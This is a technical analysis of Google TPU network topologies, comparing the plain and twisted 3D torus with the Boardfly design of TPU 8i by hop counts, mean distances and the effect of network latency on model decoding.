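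Most pairs of chips are much closer together than the 16-hop diameter. In a ring of eight, the distances from one chip to all eight positions, including its own, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with a mean of 2. In a ring of 16, the mean is 4. The mean distance in the 8 × 8 × 16 torus is about 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 hops, half the diameter. Only one of the other 1,023 chips is 16 hops from a given chip, and 6 percent are more than 12 hops away.

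The maximum distance matters when a step has to wait for its last message. In an all-to-all, every chip sends data to every other chip, so the exchange cannot end until the data between the farthest pairs arrives. At a microsecond per hop, that takes at least 16 microseconds, while the average message takes eight. The mean distance is a better guide to how much traffic the network can carry. A message that crosses eight links uses eight times as much network capacity as a message to a neighbour, so a lower mean leaves more capacity for other messages.

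### Why the diameter seldom matters in training

A dense model has no mixture of experts, so every token uses all the weights. In training, chips often work on different shares of the data. Each chip calculates gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights, and an all-reduce then adds up the gradients from all the chips. The gradient arrays are about as large as the model, or the part of it that each chip holds.

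The chips can do this with ring collectives, in which they exchange data only with their neighbours. In an all-gather on a ring of eight, each chip first sends its own piece to the chips on its left and right. It then passes on what it has just received, and after four rounds every chip has all eight pieces. An all-reduce is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. The reduce-scatter works in a similar way to the all-gather, except that each chip adds its own numbers to the data before passing it on. The links are busy in both directions nearly all the time, and no message has to share a link with traffic passing through from elsewhere.

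For large arrays, the time does not depend on the number of chips. A ring of 16 needs twice as many rounds as a ring of eight, but each piece is half the size. With rings in all three dimensions at once, the formula in How To Scale Your Model for an all-gather becomes

*T* = max [ *t* × (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)/2, *V*/(3*W*) ],

where *t* is the delay per hop, *X*, *Y* and *Z* are the sides of the torus, *V* is the size of the whole array, and *W* is the rate at which a chip can send data along one dimension, counting both directions. The first term is the delay along the longest path, which for even sides is the diameter times the delay per hop. The second is the time needed to move the data.

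On Ironwood, *W* is 200 gigabytes per second. If each hop takes a microsecond, as on the older v5e, the first term for an 8 × 8 × 16 slice is 16 microseconds. For a 1.2-gigabyte array, the second term is 2,000 microseconds, so a network with half the diameter would be no faster. The two terms are equal for an array of about 9.6 megabytes.

A large diameter can slow inference even without an all-to-all, because each piece of data in a ring collective has to travel all the way around the ring. Krause writes that the diameter of a torus "never reaches the critical path" in dense training, because ring all-reduces involve only adjacent chips. That is right for large gradients but too strong for ring collectives in general. During decode, the vectors for 64 tokens, each with 8,192 two-byte numbers, total about one megabyte. By the formula, gathering them across the slice takes 16 microseconds,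 of which moving the data takes less than two.

The torus also lets engineers match the shape of a slice to the way they divide the model. Jouppi and colleagues describe mapping data parallelism to one dimension and the splits within the model to the other two. With 512 chips, a long 4 × 4 × 32 slice might suit pipeline parallelism, while an 8 × 8 × 8 slice would be better for a job that needs high bisection bandwidth. In their examples, changing both the slice's shape and how the model was divided made training 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast.

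Small slices benefit less from the torus. Those below 64 chips generally have no wraparound links, which roughly doubles the time for most communication, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. *Morphlux* (2025) shows that several small slices in the same rack may have to share the rings in some dimensions. A slice loses a third of its bandwidth if it can use only two of its three dimensions, and two thirds if it can use only one.

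### How optical switches build a slice

Google assembles its large 3D tori from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Each cube fits in one rack with its host computers. Copper cables and circuit boards connect the chips within the cube. Each of the six faces has 16 chips with a link pointing outwards, so 96 optical links leave the cube. They lead to optical circuit switches (OCS), which use tiny movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre into another without reading the data. A link through an OCS therefore counts as a single hop, like a copper link.

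A TPU v4 pod has 48 of these switches, 16 for each of the three dimensions. Within a dimension, each switch serves one of the 16 positions on a cube's face, and every cube has a fibre to it from that position on each of the two opposite faces. The switch can connect the outgoing side of any cube to the incoming side of any cube, including the same one.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) give an example using Ironwood in *TPUv7*. If a job needs only one cube, the mirrors connect each chip on the top face to the chip at the same position on the bottom face, which closes each vertical ring of four chips. To make a 4 × 4 × 8 slice, the mirrors connect the top of cube A to the bottom of cube B, and the top of B to the bottom of A, so the 16 vertical rings have eight chips each. The two cubes can be in different parts of the data centre.

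When someone submits a job, Google's scheduling software picks enough free cubes. A second program then assigns each cube a place in the torus and sets the mirrors, which takes milliseconds. After a health check, the software gives every chip a table of routes that stays fixed for the whole job. On TPU v3, by contrast, a 256-chip job had to wait until 256 adjacent chips were idle.

If a machine in a cube breaks, the switches let the scheduler restart the job from its last saved state with a different cube in that position. This makes a big difference for slices of about a thousand chips or more, because the job needs all its chips at once. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that without the switches, each host would have to be available 99.9 percent of the time to get reasonable use out of large slices. With them, 99 percent is enough for most slice sizes.

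If an OCS fails, every cube loses the connection at one position in one dimension. Packets can avoid the gap by taking one hop in another dimension and continuing along a neighbouring ring. In a test by Zu and colleagues, losing one switch reduced the all-to-all throughput of a 4 × 4 × 4 slice by 8 percent. They report 99.98 percent availability for the TPU v4 machines. The switches and other optical parts account for less than 5 percent of the machine's cost and less than 3 percent of its power.

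### The twisted torus

The mirrors can also connect the cubes as a twisted torus, in which a wraparound link returns to the start of a different row rather than the same row as in a plain torus. For an 8 × 8 × 16 slice, Google shifts the wraparound links of the two short dimensions by eight places along the long one.

The twist shortens some routes. In the plain torus, the farthest chip is four hops away in the first dimension, four in the second and eight in the third, for a total of 16. In the twisted torus, data can reach the same chip in eight hops. It takes four hops in the first dimension, using the wraparound link, which also moves it eight places along the third, and then four hops in the second. The farthest chips are now 12 hops away.

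The distances for the twisted shapes below come from formulas in *Symmetric Interconnection Networks from Cubic Crystal Lattices* (Camarero, Martínez and Beivide, 2013). The twists in that paper match those that Zu and colleagues describe for TPU v4. Cubic slices such as 4 × 4 × 4 have no twisted version here because their dimensions are already equal.

| Slice | Chips | Plain diameter | Plain mean | Twisted diameter | Twisted mean |
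|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 6 | 3 | – | – |
| 4 × 4 × 8 | 128 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 × 8 × 8 | 256 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 12 | 6 | – | – |
| 8 × 8 × 16 | 1,024 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 7.0 |

Twisting also spreads traffic more evenly over the three dimensions. Camarero and colleagues calculate that this and the shorter routes raise the maximum throughput for uniform traffic by 71 percent for shapes like 4 × 4 × 8 and by 37 percent for shapes like 4 × 8 × 8. Jouppi and colleagues measured similar gains of 63 and 31 percent on TPU v4 with large all-to-all messages. The twist needs no extra hardware, only different mirror positions and routes.

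### Which torus to compare with Boardfly

Google's figure of 16 hops is for a plain torus. Boardfly's maximum of seven hops is 56 percent lower, but only 42 percent lower than the 12 hops of a twisted torus with the same number of chips. The twisted torus is a realistic alternative. On one day in November 2022, 86 percent of the TPU v4 slices that could be twisted were twisted. The split was closer for 8 × 8 × 16 slices, where twisted ones made up 1.8 percent of all slices and plain ones 1.4 percent. Patel and colleagues also describe twisting on Ironwood, and *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) lists both plain and twisted tori as standard job shapes for the TPU networks from v4 to 8t.

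The size of the torus makes a bigger difference. Google uses a 1,024-chip torus to compare hops, but the Ironwood pod in its headline compute comparison has only 256 chips. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* describes this smaller pod as the one suited to inference and reports that Ironwood pods use a 2D or 3D torus depending on their scale. That would allow a 16 × 16 grid with a diameter of 16 hops. But Google Cloud lists 256 Ironwood chips as 4 × 8 × 8 and states that slices of 64 or more chips consist of cubes in a 3D torus. This stronger evidence gives a diameter of 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 hops, or six if the torus is twisted.

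Boardfly's seven hops are therefore three fewer than in a plain torus of 256 chips and one more than in a twisted one, although a full Boardfly pod has 4.5 times as many chips. Many inference jobs need fewer than 256 chips. *Morphlux* notes that models rarely exceed the memory of all the TPUs in a rack. For Ironwood, a rack is a single cube of 64 chips, with about 12 terabytes of HBM and a diameter of six hops. Google's comparison is most relevant to jobs that spread over roughly a thousand chips, either because the model and its KV caches need the memory or because the operator wants shorter decode steps.

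## How Boardfly connects the chips

Boardfly replaces the grid of the torus with a hierarchy. Four chips make up a board, eight boards make up a group of 32 chips, and 36 groups make up a pod of 1,152 chips. The boards in a group are fully connected, meaning each has a direct link to the other seven. The groups in a pod are also fully connected, each with a direct link to the other 35.

Connecting every chip in a pod directly to every other would take 1,151 links per chip, but a TPU 8i has only about seven. Boardfly therefore has the chips in each group share their links. The 32 chips in a group together have enough optical links to reach all 35 other groups, which no single chip could do. A chip that lacks the link it needs passes its data to a chip that has it, and this detour accounts for most of the hops in Boardfly.

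### Counting the links

According to Gupta and Mugazambi, 16 links leave each board, or four per chip if Google spreads them evenly. Eleven of the 16 run over copper cables to other boards in the same group. A board needs only seven links to reach the seven other boards, so some pairs of boards must share more than one. The remaining five links are optical, which gives a group of eight boards 40 optical links. The group needs 35 of these to reach the 35 other groups, leaving five spare.

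| Level | Consists of | Chips | Links inside it | Links leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 4 chips | 4 | on the board | 16 |
| Group | 8 boards | 32 | copper cables | 40 |
| Pod | 36 groups | 1,152 | optical fibres | – |

xpu.pub takes a group to be one rack. That would suit the copper cables, which work only over short distances at high speed. The optical links have to span the whole pod, and they run through optical circuit switches, as in the large torus machines. There are 630 pairs of groups, so the mirrors have to hold at least 630 light paths in place.

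Boardfly's shorter routes come mainly from how its links are arranged, since it doesn't need more links than a torus. With one link for each pair at every level, a pod has 1,728 links on the boards, 1,008 copper links and 630 optical links. That is an average of 5.84 per chip, slightly below the six of a 3D torus. Even if Google uses every link it lists, each chip on a fully connected board has only seven. Boardfly also has fewer optical links, at most 1.25 per chip, compared with 1.5 for the 64-chip cubes of the torus.

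### Where the seven hops come from

Suppose that each pair of boards in a group shares a single copper link, each pair of groups shares a single optical link, and each link ends at one particular chip. A packet has to travel from chip 1 on board 1 of group 1 to chip 1 on board 8 of group 20. The only optical link between the two groups starts at chip 3 on board 5. In the worst case, the packet takes this route:

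1. Across board 1 to chip 4, which has the copper link to board 5.
2. Over copper to chip 2 on board 5.
3. Across board 5 to chip 3, which has the optical link to group 20.
4. Over the optical link to chip 2 on board 6 of group 20.
5. Across board 6 to chip 4, which has the copper link to board 8.
6. Over copper to chip 3 on board 8.
7. Across board 8 to chip 1.

The packet takes three hops within its own group, one to the other group, and three more to reach its destination there. Many packets need fewer. This one wouldn't need the first hop if board 1's copper link to board 5 were on chip 1. The number of hops doesn't depend on which two groups are involved, because every pair of groups has its own link.

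Krause proves the same limit of seven and also checked it in August 2026 with a software model of the full pod. A search for the shortest routes in the model, with detours through other groups allowed, found a maximum distance of exactly seven. The model starts from Google's published counts and assumes single links, as the calculation above does, so the check shows that Google's figures are consistent with one another but not how Google wired the real machine.

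Seven hops is more than the theoretical minimum for this many chips. A chip with seven links can reach at most seven chips in one hop, 42 more in two, 252 more in three and 1,512 more in four. Four hops could therefore be enough for 1,152 chips in principle, as Krause points out. Boardfly needs more because many of its links lead to chips that are already close. For example, a chip's three neighbours on its board are linked to one another. However, short links are cheap, and the theoretical minimum ignores cable length and failures. The plain torus is much further from its own minimum. It needs 16 hops to connect 1,024 chips, while six links per chip could in principle connect them within five.

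### A ring or a fully connected board

The seven-hop route requires each chip to have a direct link to the other three on its board, but Google's descriptions conflict on whether it does. Gupta and Mugazambi write that each tray (board) forms a "four-chip ring", but a caption in the same article describes "four fully connected chips". A ring lacks the two diagonal links, so chips at opposite corners of the board are two hops apart.

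Having two links per board shortens the longest route, which crosses four boards and could otherwise need an extra hop on each. With single links between boards and groups, the maximum distance within a group would rise from three hops to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and the maximum for the pod would rise from seven hops to 5 + 1 + 5 = 11.

Most sources describe the four chips on a board as fully connected. Vahdat's announcement uses the same wording as the caption, and xpu.pub also describes four fully connected chips. In October 2026, Kushnir and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, wrote of "fully connected four-chip boards". These sources are less independent than they seem, because the paper cites Google's April announcement for the structure and xpu.pub reproduces Google's diagram. ServeTheHome's report on the Hot Chips talk doesn't settle the question, because it mentions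 eight trays of four TPUs but not the links inside a tray.

Some circumstantial evidence also favors the ring. If each chip has four links that leave the board, it has six links in total with a ring and seven with full connection. A 3D torus needs six, and TPU 8t, which uses a torus, has the same total link bandwidth as TPU 8i. Six equal links would each have 400 gigabytes per second, exactly twice Ironwood's figure, whereas seven would each have about 343. According to Tom's Hardware, the new TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t but has a Boardfly network. If that silicon has only the six links of the torus, and if Google kept the same link counts per board, the four chips on a TPU 8tx board can only form a ring. Neither condition is certain, since the silicon could have a port that the torus leaves unused. The bandwidth comparison also assumes equal links, but links on a board may be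 narrower than those leaving it.

A ring might even be compatible with seven hops. The figure of 11 assumes that the links end at inconvenient chips, but Google has some freedom in placing them because each board has four more copper links than it needs to reach the other boards. With well-placed links, every chip in a group might be within three hops of the right optical link.

Full connection is still the more likely reading because it gives Google's figure of seven hops without any special placement, and Google's engineers used it again six months after the announcement. The mean distances and slice figures below are based on full connection.

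### The mean distance

Boardfly lowers the maximum distance between chips from 16 hops to seven compared with a torus of the same size, but it lowers the average distance by a smaller proportion. Calculating that average starts with the distance from a chip to the one chip in its group that has the required optical link.

In one case out of eight, that chip is on the same board. It is then either the sending chip itself, at distance zero, or one of three neighbours at distance one, for a mean of 3/4. In the other seven cases, the data has to cross a copper link. Getting to the start of that link takes another 3/4 of a hop on average, and so does getting from its end to the right chip, if the links end at random chips. The mean distance *e* to the optical link is therefore

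*e* = 1/8 × 3/4 + 7/8 × (3/4 + 1 + 3/4) ≈ 2.28 hops.

The mean distance within the destination group is also 2.28 hops, so a route between two groups averages 2.28 + 1 + 2.28 = 5.56 hops. With 32 groups, or 1,024 chips, one destination in 32 is in the sender's own group, at a mean distance of 2.28 hops, which brings the overall mean to about 5.5 hops.

A plain torus with 1,024 chips has a mean of eight hops. Boardfly's mean is about 30 percent lower, and its maximum is 56 percent lower. A twisted torus has a mean of seven hops, so Boardfly's mean is only about 20 percent lower than that. If the boards are rings and the links end at random chips, the same calculation gives Boardfly a mean of 6.4 hops.

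Boardfly's main advantage is that it has no very long routes, although nearly a quarter of its routes take the maximum of seven hops. In the torus, 448 of the other 1,023 chips are no more than seven hops from a given chip, and distances near the torus's maximum are rare.

These Boardfly figures are for direct routes, which use at most one optical link. A detour through a third group can save a hop or two if the sending chip has an optical link to that group and the group's own link to the destination starts nearby. Counting such detours would lower the mean somewhat, but each one uses two optical links instead of one.

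### Smaller slices

If a job runs on one complete group of 32 chips, its data stays on the boards and copper cables, and no two chips are more than three hops apart. If the job uses a second group, data between the groups crosses an optical link, and the maximum rises to seven hops. The maximum stays at seven up to the full pod, whereas in a torus it keeps growing as chips are added.

The Boardfly figures in the table assume slices made of complete groups, with one optical link between each pair of groups. As in the earlier torus calculations, the means include each chip's zero distance to itself.

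| Chips | Torus shape | Boardfly diameter | Plain torus diameter | Twisted torus diameter | Boardfly mean | Plain torus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 × 4 × 4 | 3 | 5 | – | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 4 × 4 × 4 | up to 7 | 6 | – | 3.9 | 3 |
| 128 | 4 × 4 × 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 × 8 × 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 512 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 7 | 12 | – | 5.4 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 7 | 16 | 12 | 5.5 | 8 |

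The torus figure for 32 chips assumes wraparound links in the two longer dimensions. Slices of this size generally lack these links, which raises the diameter to seven and makes Boardfly's lead larger than the table shows. The twisted shapes follow Google Cloud's rule that each side must be as long as the shortest side or twice as long.

This version of Boardfly has little or no advantage over a torus at 64, 128 or 256 chips. A plain torus has a shorter mean distance at all three sizes, and a twisted torus also has a smaller diameter at 128 and 256 chips. At 512 chips, Boardfly is better on both measures.

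Google could improve the smaller slices by using more of the optical links. If only one optical link connected the groups in a two-group slice, each group's 32 chips would share it and the group's other 39 optical links would be unused. If all 40 led to the other group and each chip had at least one, any chip could cross directly and reach its destination in at most three more hops. A 64-chip slice would then have a diameter of at most four, compared with six for the torus.

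With four groups, each group could have 13 links to each of the others, enough for every board to have at least one link to every other group. A packet would need at most one hop on its board, one optical hop and three hops at the other end. That total of five would be better than even the twisted torus. With eight groups, each pair has only five links, so not every board can have its own link to every other group, and the benefit shrinks.

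The optical switches make this kind of rewiring possible in principle, and ServeTheHome reports that TPU 8i supports several topologies, including Boardfly. Google describes Boardfly only for the full pod, so smaller slices may or may not use these extra links. According to Krause, the arrangement with single links is practical because any selection of groups from a fully connected pod is itself fully connected, so the scheduler can give a job whichever groups are free without moving any of the switches' mirrors.

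### 1,152 chips or 1,024

Google gives two sizes for the pod. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Boardfly connects up to 1,152 chips, but also that the 36 groups contain "up to 1,024 active chips". They don't explain the difference of 128 chips, or four groups.

The additional chips are most likely spares, though this is an inference. Google can't be holding back the same number of chips in every group, because 128 does not divide evenly by 36. The simplest alternative is that it holds back four whole groups. Any 32 of the 36 groups could run a 1,024-chip job, so the scheduler could replace a failed group just as it replaces a failed cube in a torus. ServeTheHome reports that TPU 8t has spares for this purpose. The drawback of replacing whole groups is that a single broken chip could take 31 working ones out of the job.

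Convenience may also play a part, because a power of two like 1,024 makes it easier to divide a model's layers and experts equally among the chips.

Google's headline compute figure for the pod includes all 1,152 chips, so a pod with 1,024 active chips provides 11 percent less. The difference doesn't affect the hop comparison, because Boardfly's diameter is seven hops with either 32 or 36 groups.

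### From Dragonfly to Boardfly

Boardfly takes its basic idea and part of its name from Dragonfly, a supercomputer network that Kim, Dally and two colleagues presented in 2008 in *Technology-Driven, Highly-Scalable Dragonfly Topology*. The four worked at Northwestern University, Stanford University, the supercomputer maker Cray, and Google. They designed Dragonfly for machines in which separate routers carry data between processors. Router makers had begun to build high-radix models, which have many ports. These let data pass through fewer routers but require longer cables, and cables were the main cost of a network, especially the long ones between cabinets. At 2008 prices, optical cables were cheaper than electrical ones beyond about 10 metres.

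Kim and colleagues therefore wanted a network in which a packet on its shortest route crosses at most one long cable. Linking every router directly to every other would achieve this, but each router would need about 2√*N* ports for *N* processors. A machine with 16,384 processors would need 256 ports per router, and advanced routers at the time had 64.

Their solution was to link a few routers into a group and treat the group as one very large router. If a group has *a* routers with *h* long cables each, its *ah* long cables can reach *ah* other groups, so the machine can have *ah* + 1 groups. In a small example from the paper, each group has four routers, and each router has two processors and two long cables. The group's eight long cables reach eight other groups, so the machine has nine groups and 72 processors, using routers with just seven ports. With 64-port routers, the same design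 can connect more than 256,000 processors. A packet needs at most three hops between routers: one in its own group, one over a long cable and one in the destination group.

Kim and colleagues calculated that, for machines with at least 16,000 processors, a Dragonfly would cost 20 percent less than a flattened butterfly and 52 percent less than a folded Clos, two other networks built from high-radix routers.

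In Boardfly, a board of four chips takes the place of the Dragonfly router. A group has eight boards with five optical links each, so the formula allows 41 groups, or 1,312 chips, but Google uses only 36 groups. A board is a less capable router than a single device would be, because data that arrives at one chip and leaves from another needs a hop across the board. The longest route passes through four boards, so it can need up to four of these hops in addition to Dragonfly's three, for a maximum of seven.

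Dragonfly may also explain why Google runs 11 copper links from each board when seven would connect the group. A packet between two groups usually crosses two local links but only one long one, so Kim and colleagues recommend about twice as many local links as long ones. Boardfly has 11 local copper links and five long optical links, a ratio of 2.2 to one. With seven copper links, the ratio would be 1.4 to one, and the copper links would probably fill up before the optical ones.

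Like Dragonfly, Boardfly uses at most one long link per direct route. In a large torus, by contrast, every fourth link along a ring is optical because it connects two cubes. A 16-hop route through the 1,024-chip torus crosses four optical links, and an average route crosses two.

### Chips in place of switches

Boardfly, as Gupta and Mugazambi describe it, has no packet switches between the chips. A packet switch is a separate device that reads each packet's destination and sends the packet out through the right port. The optical circuit switches between Boardfly's groups only reflect light, so they cannot choose a route for a packet. Some descriptions of Boardfly wrongly include packet switches. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, for instance, calls it "a fabric of high-radix switches" and contrasts this with the direct links of a torus.

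The TPUs route traffic themselves, as in a torus. "The endpoint is the router", as Krause puts it. Google calls Boardfly a high-radix design, which may have caused the confusion. The term can hardly refer to the individual chip, which has only six or seven links. It makes more sense for the group, whose 40 optical links let it act as one large router.

Google therefore doesn't have to buy packet switches for the pod, but the chips have to carry one another's traffic. The average route has 5.5 hops, so four or five other chips forward the data along the way, each using some of its own link bandwidth.

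## Why network delay matters for reasoning models and agents

Boardfly's shorter routes save users time only if chips spend a noticeable part of each decode step waiting for data to cross the network. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. A model writes its output one token at a time, and each decode step has to wait for the one before it.
2. Within a step, the chips exchange data in nearly every layer.
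3. The messages are often so small that the delay before they arrive outweighs the time it takes to transmit them.
4. That delay grows with the number of hops.
5. Reasoning models and agents need thousands of dependent steps, so microseconds add up to seconds.

The argument applies only to models that decode token by token. A diffusion language model instead drafts its whole output at once and then refines it. Ma and Patterson identify such models as the one recent trend that calls for more compute rather than better memory or networks.

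Models that decode this way exchange data frequently. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 dispatch and combine operations in one pass through a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. The share of decoding time these exchanges take varies. In a GPU example from *flash-comm* (2026), all-reduces took 1.68 milliseconds of a 14.73-millisecond decode step, so eliminating that time would have shortened the step by only 11.4 percent.

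### Ma and Patterson's case for low latency

Ma and Patterson made most of this argument in their January 2026 paper, where they wrote, "Latency trumps bandwidth for frequent, small messages in a big network." Engineers had designed supercomputer networks mainly for bandwidth, because training moves large arrays. Decode uses small batches, so its messages are small, but it sends them often and, with large models, between many chips.

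In their overview of hardware bottlenecks, they list network latency as a primary bottleneck for ordinary decode and mixtures of experts, but not for reasoning models, where the primary bottlenecks are memory capacity and bandwidth. The network becomes a bottleneck for reasoning models only indirectly, if long chains of thought need so much memory that the operator has to add chips, which increases the number of hops.

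This corrects the last of the five premises. A chain of 10,000 thought tokens multiplies the network delay of each step by 10,000, but it multiplies the time spent on memory reads and arithmetic by the same number. The user waits longer in total, but the network's share of the wait stays roughly the same.

Several of their proposals resemble features of TPU 8i:

| Ma and Patterson's proposal | TPU 8i |
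|---|---|
| A network with high connectivity, such as a tree, a dragonfly or a high-dimensional torus | Boardfly, which derives from Dragonfly |
| Collectives that run inside the network | The CAE adds up data as it arrives at each chip |
| A compute engine close to the network interface | The CAE is on the I/O die, beside the network circuits |
| Small arriving packets go directly to SRAM | The CAE avoids HBM accesses during collectives |
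| More memory per chip, so that a model needs fewer chips | 288 GB of HBM, up from 192 GB on Ironwood |
| A spare chip nearby | Possibly the 128 chips beyond the 1,024 active ones |
| Old or made-up data in place of a late message | Nothing announced |

TPU 8i does not fully match the paper's recommendations. The paper's example of in-network processing is a tree that adds up data as it crosses the network, whereas in Boardfly the TPUs do the adding. The paper also recommends flash memory stacked like HBM, but TPU 8i has no stacked flash.

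The paper is very unlikely to have led to the design. Kushnir and colleagues note that companies commit billions of dollars to an accelerator generation years before they deploy it, so Google must have settled the main features of TPU 8i long before January 2026. Ma and Patterson may also have discussed these ideas with the chip's designers, who are their colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from outsiders would be.

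Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia reached a similar conclusion in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025). They modelled decode on hypothetical chips, taking the time per token as the longer of the compute time and the memory time, plus any delay that the chips cannot hide. They assumed three collectives per layer, at 0.2 microseconds each with fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds each with more.

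Davies and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 70B would produce 486 tokens per second for one user on eight chips and about 2,100 on 128 chips, so 16 times as many chips give only 4.3 times the speed. The gain is limited because each token requires 240 collectives, three for each of the model's 80 layers, and these take longer on more chips. Together, they assume, the collectives take 48 microseconds on eight chips, or 2 percent of the time per token, and 360 microseconds on 128 chips, or about three quarters. They conclude that each collective must take around a microsecond, because slower ones waste the memory bandwidth that the additional chips provide.

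### What one exchange costs

A simple formula separates the part of an exchange that Boardfly can shorten from the parts it can't:

*T* = *F* + *h* × *t* + *V*/*W*

*F* is the fixed delay for starting and finishing the exchange, *h* is the number of hops, and *t* is the delay per hop. *V* is the amount of data a chip sends, and *W* is how fast it can send that data. If a torus and a Boardfly network use the same chips and link speeds, they differ mainly in *h*. The formula ignores congestion.

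Google's TPU 8i specifications don't include a value for *t*. The best available figure for a TPU is the one microsecond per hop in *How To Scale Your Model*, which may be too high for an all-to-all. The textbook uses it for ring collectives, in which each chip receives data and then sends it on. In an all-to-all, a chip's router can forward passing packets without involving the rest of the chip, which is probably faster. Davies and colleagues assume 0.1 microseconds for a single hop and mention that Anton, a specialised supercomputer, achieved 0.05.

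At one microsecond per hop, the hops on the longest route take 16 microseconds in a 1,024-chip torus and 7 in Boardfly, so both networks miss the one-microsecond target. At 0.1 microseconds per hop, they take 1.6 and 0.7 microseconds, so only Boardfly would meet the target, and only if the fixed delay added no more than 0.3 microseconds.

### Nine fewer hops

Consider a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers on 1,024 chips. Each layer has two all-to-alls, so each token needs 120 exchanges in sequence. The longest route has 16 hops in a plain torus and seven in Boardfly. If every exchange has to wait for a message on the longest route, Boardfly saves nine hops each time. At a microsecond per hop, this comes to

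120 × 9 × 1 µs = 1,080 µs = 1.08 milliseconds per token,

or 10.8 seconds over 10,000 tokens. This is the most that the hop count can save in this example.

Whether an exchange waits for the longest route depends on the software. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* describes a protocol in which each GPU sends its tokens, writes a small flag to every other GPU, and then waits until it has received a flag from each of them. On a torus where the farthest chip is 16 hops away, this protocol would wait for that chip's flag even if the chip had no tokens to send.

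Software could instead let a token continue as soon as its own experts have returned their results. If its eight experts are on randomly chosen chips, the farthest is about 12 hops away on average in the torus and just under seven in Boardfly, a difference of about five. The mean distances differ by only 2.5 hops, which understates the benefit because a token must wait for all its experts.

| Distance compared | Hops saved | Saved per token, 1 µs per hop | Saved over 10,000 tokens, 1 µs per hop | Saved over 10,000 tokens, 0.1 µs per hop |
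|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, plain torus | 9 | 1.08 ms | 10.8 s | 1.08 s |
| Farthest of eight experts, plain torus | about 5 | 0.6 ms | 6 s | 0.6 s |
| Maximum, twisted torus | 5 | 0.60 ms | 6.0 s | 0.60 s |
| Mean, plain torus | 2.5 | 0.30 ms | 3.0 s | 0.30 s |
| Mean, twisted torus | 1.5 | 0.18 ms | 1.8 s | 0.18 s |

If each step on the torus takes 10 milliseconds, generating 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds. The largest saving in the table is then 11 percent of that time, and the smallest is 0.2 percent. Changing only the delay per hop changes the saving by a factor of ten, so the case for Boardfly depends heavily on that delay, which Google hasn't published.

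### Larger messages

Fewer hops save the same number of microseconds whatever the message size, but that saving is a smaller share of the exchange time when there is more data to send. In the next table, each token's vector has 8,192 two-byte numbers and goes to eight other chips. A TPU 8i can send 1,200 gigabytes per second if it uses all its links at once, and the table assumes the same speed for the torus. The times are for the longest routes at one microsecond per hop, and they exclude the fixed delay.

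| Tokens per chip | Time to send the data | Total, torus | Total, Boardfly | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 µs | 16.1 µs | 7.1 µs | 56% |
| 64 | 7 µs | 23 µs | 14 µs | 39% |
| 256 | 28 µs | 44 µs | 35 µs | 20% |
| 8,192 | 895 µs | 911 µs | 902 µs | 1% |

The last row corresponds to prefill, which software usually splits into chunks of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. Fewer hops barely help prefill. The first three rows correspond to decode, where the reduction varies a lot with batch size.

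The real transmission times are longer because each chip's links also carry data forwarded for other chips. Messages therefore stop being "small" at lower batch sizes than the table suggests.

### Delays that don't depend on hops

Measurements support the claim that small exchanges are slow for reasons other than bandwidth, but also suggest that hops are often not the main reason. Nvidia's *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* reports that with a few tokens per GPU, transferring the data would take less than a microsecond, but dispatch and combine together took tens of microseconds per layer. The GPUs in these tests connect through switches, so data doesn't pass through a chain of other GPUs as it does on a torus. Most of the time went to fixed overheads such as synchronisation.

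The engineers reduced some of this overhead in software. In their faster protocol, the receiving GPU fills its buffer in advance with a value that real data never takes. Once incoming data has overwritten every such value, the transfer is complete, so the sender doesn't need a separate flag or the memory barrier that normally precedes it. With this and other changes, dispatch and combine ran 1.2 to 3 times as fast as with DeepEP, a widely used communication library, and the largest gains came at small batch sizes.

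On Ironwood, which uses a torus network, merging two small all-gathers into one in each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 mixture-of-experts layers produced a measured saving of about 80 microseconds per layer. Ibarra and colleagues add this up to 4.64 milliseconds per step. Over 10,000 steps, that would be 46 seconds, more than four times the maximum saving from removing nine hops from every exchange.

Both cases show that *F* can be much larger than the travel time, and the percentage that Boardfly saves depends on it. For a small message on 1,024 chips, at a microsecond per hop, the reduction is 9/(*F* + 16):

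| Fixed delay per exchange | Torus | Boardfly | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 µs | 18 µs | 9 µs | 50% |
| 5 µs | 21 µs | 12 µs | 43% |
| 20 µs | 36 µs | 27 µs | 25% |
| 64 µs | 80 µs | 71 µs | 11% |

The five-microsecond row fits the small all-gather in *How To Scale Your Model*, which took eight microseconds instead of the predicted three. The last row totals 80 microseconds on the torus, like the all-gather that Google removed. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that Boardfly improves latency by up to 50 percent for communication-heavy workloads. In the formula, fewer hops can produce that improvement only if the fixed delay is about two microseconds or less.

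Reducing the fixed delay also makes the hops more important. If better software and the CAE cut *F* from 20 to 5 microseconds, Boardfly's advantage would rise from 25 to 43 percent. The CAE and Boardfly therefore complement each other, since shorter routes would make a much smaller relative difference on a chip with slow collectives.

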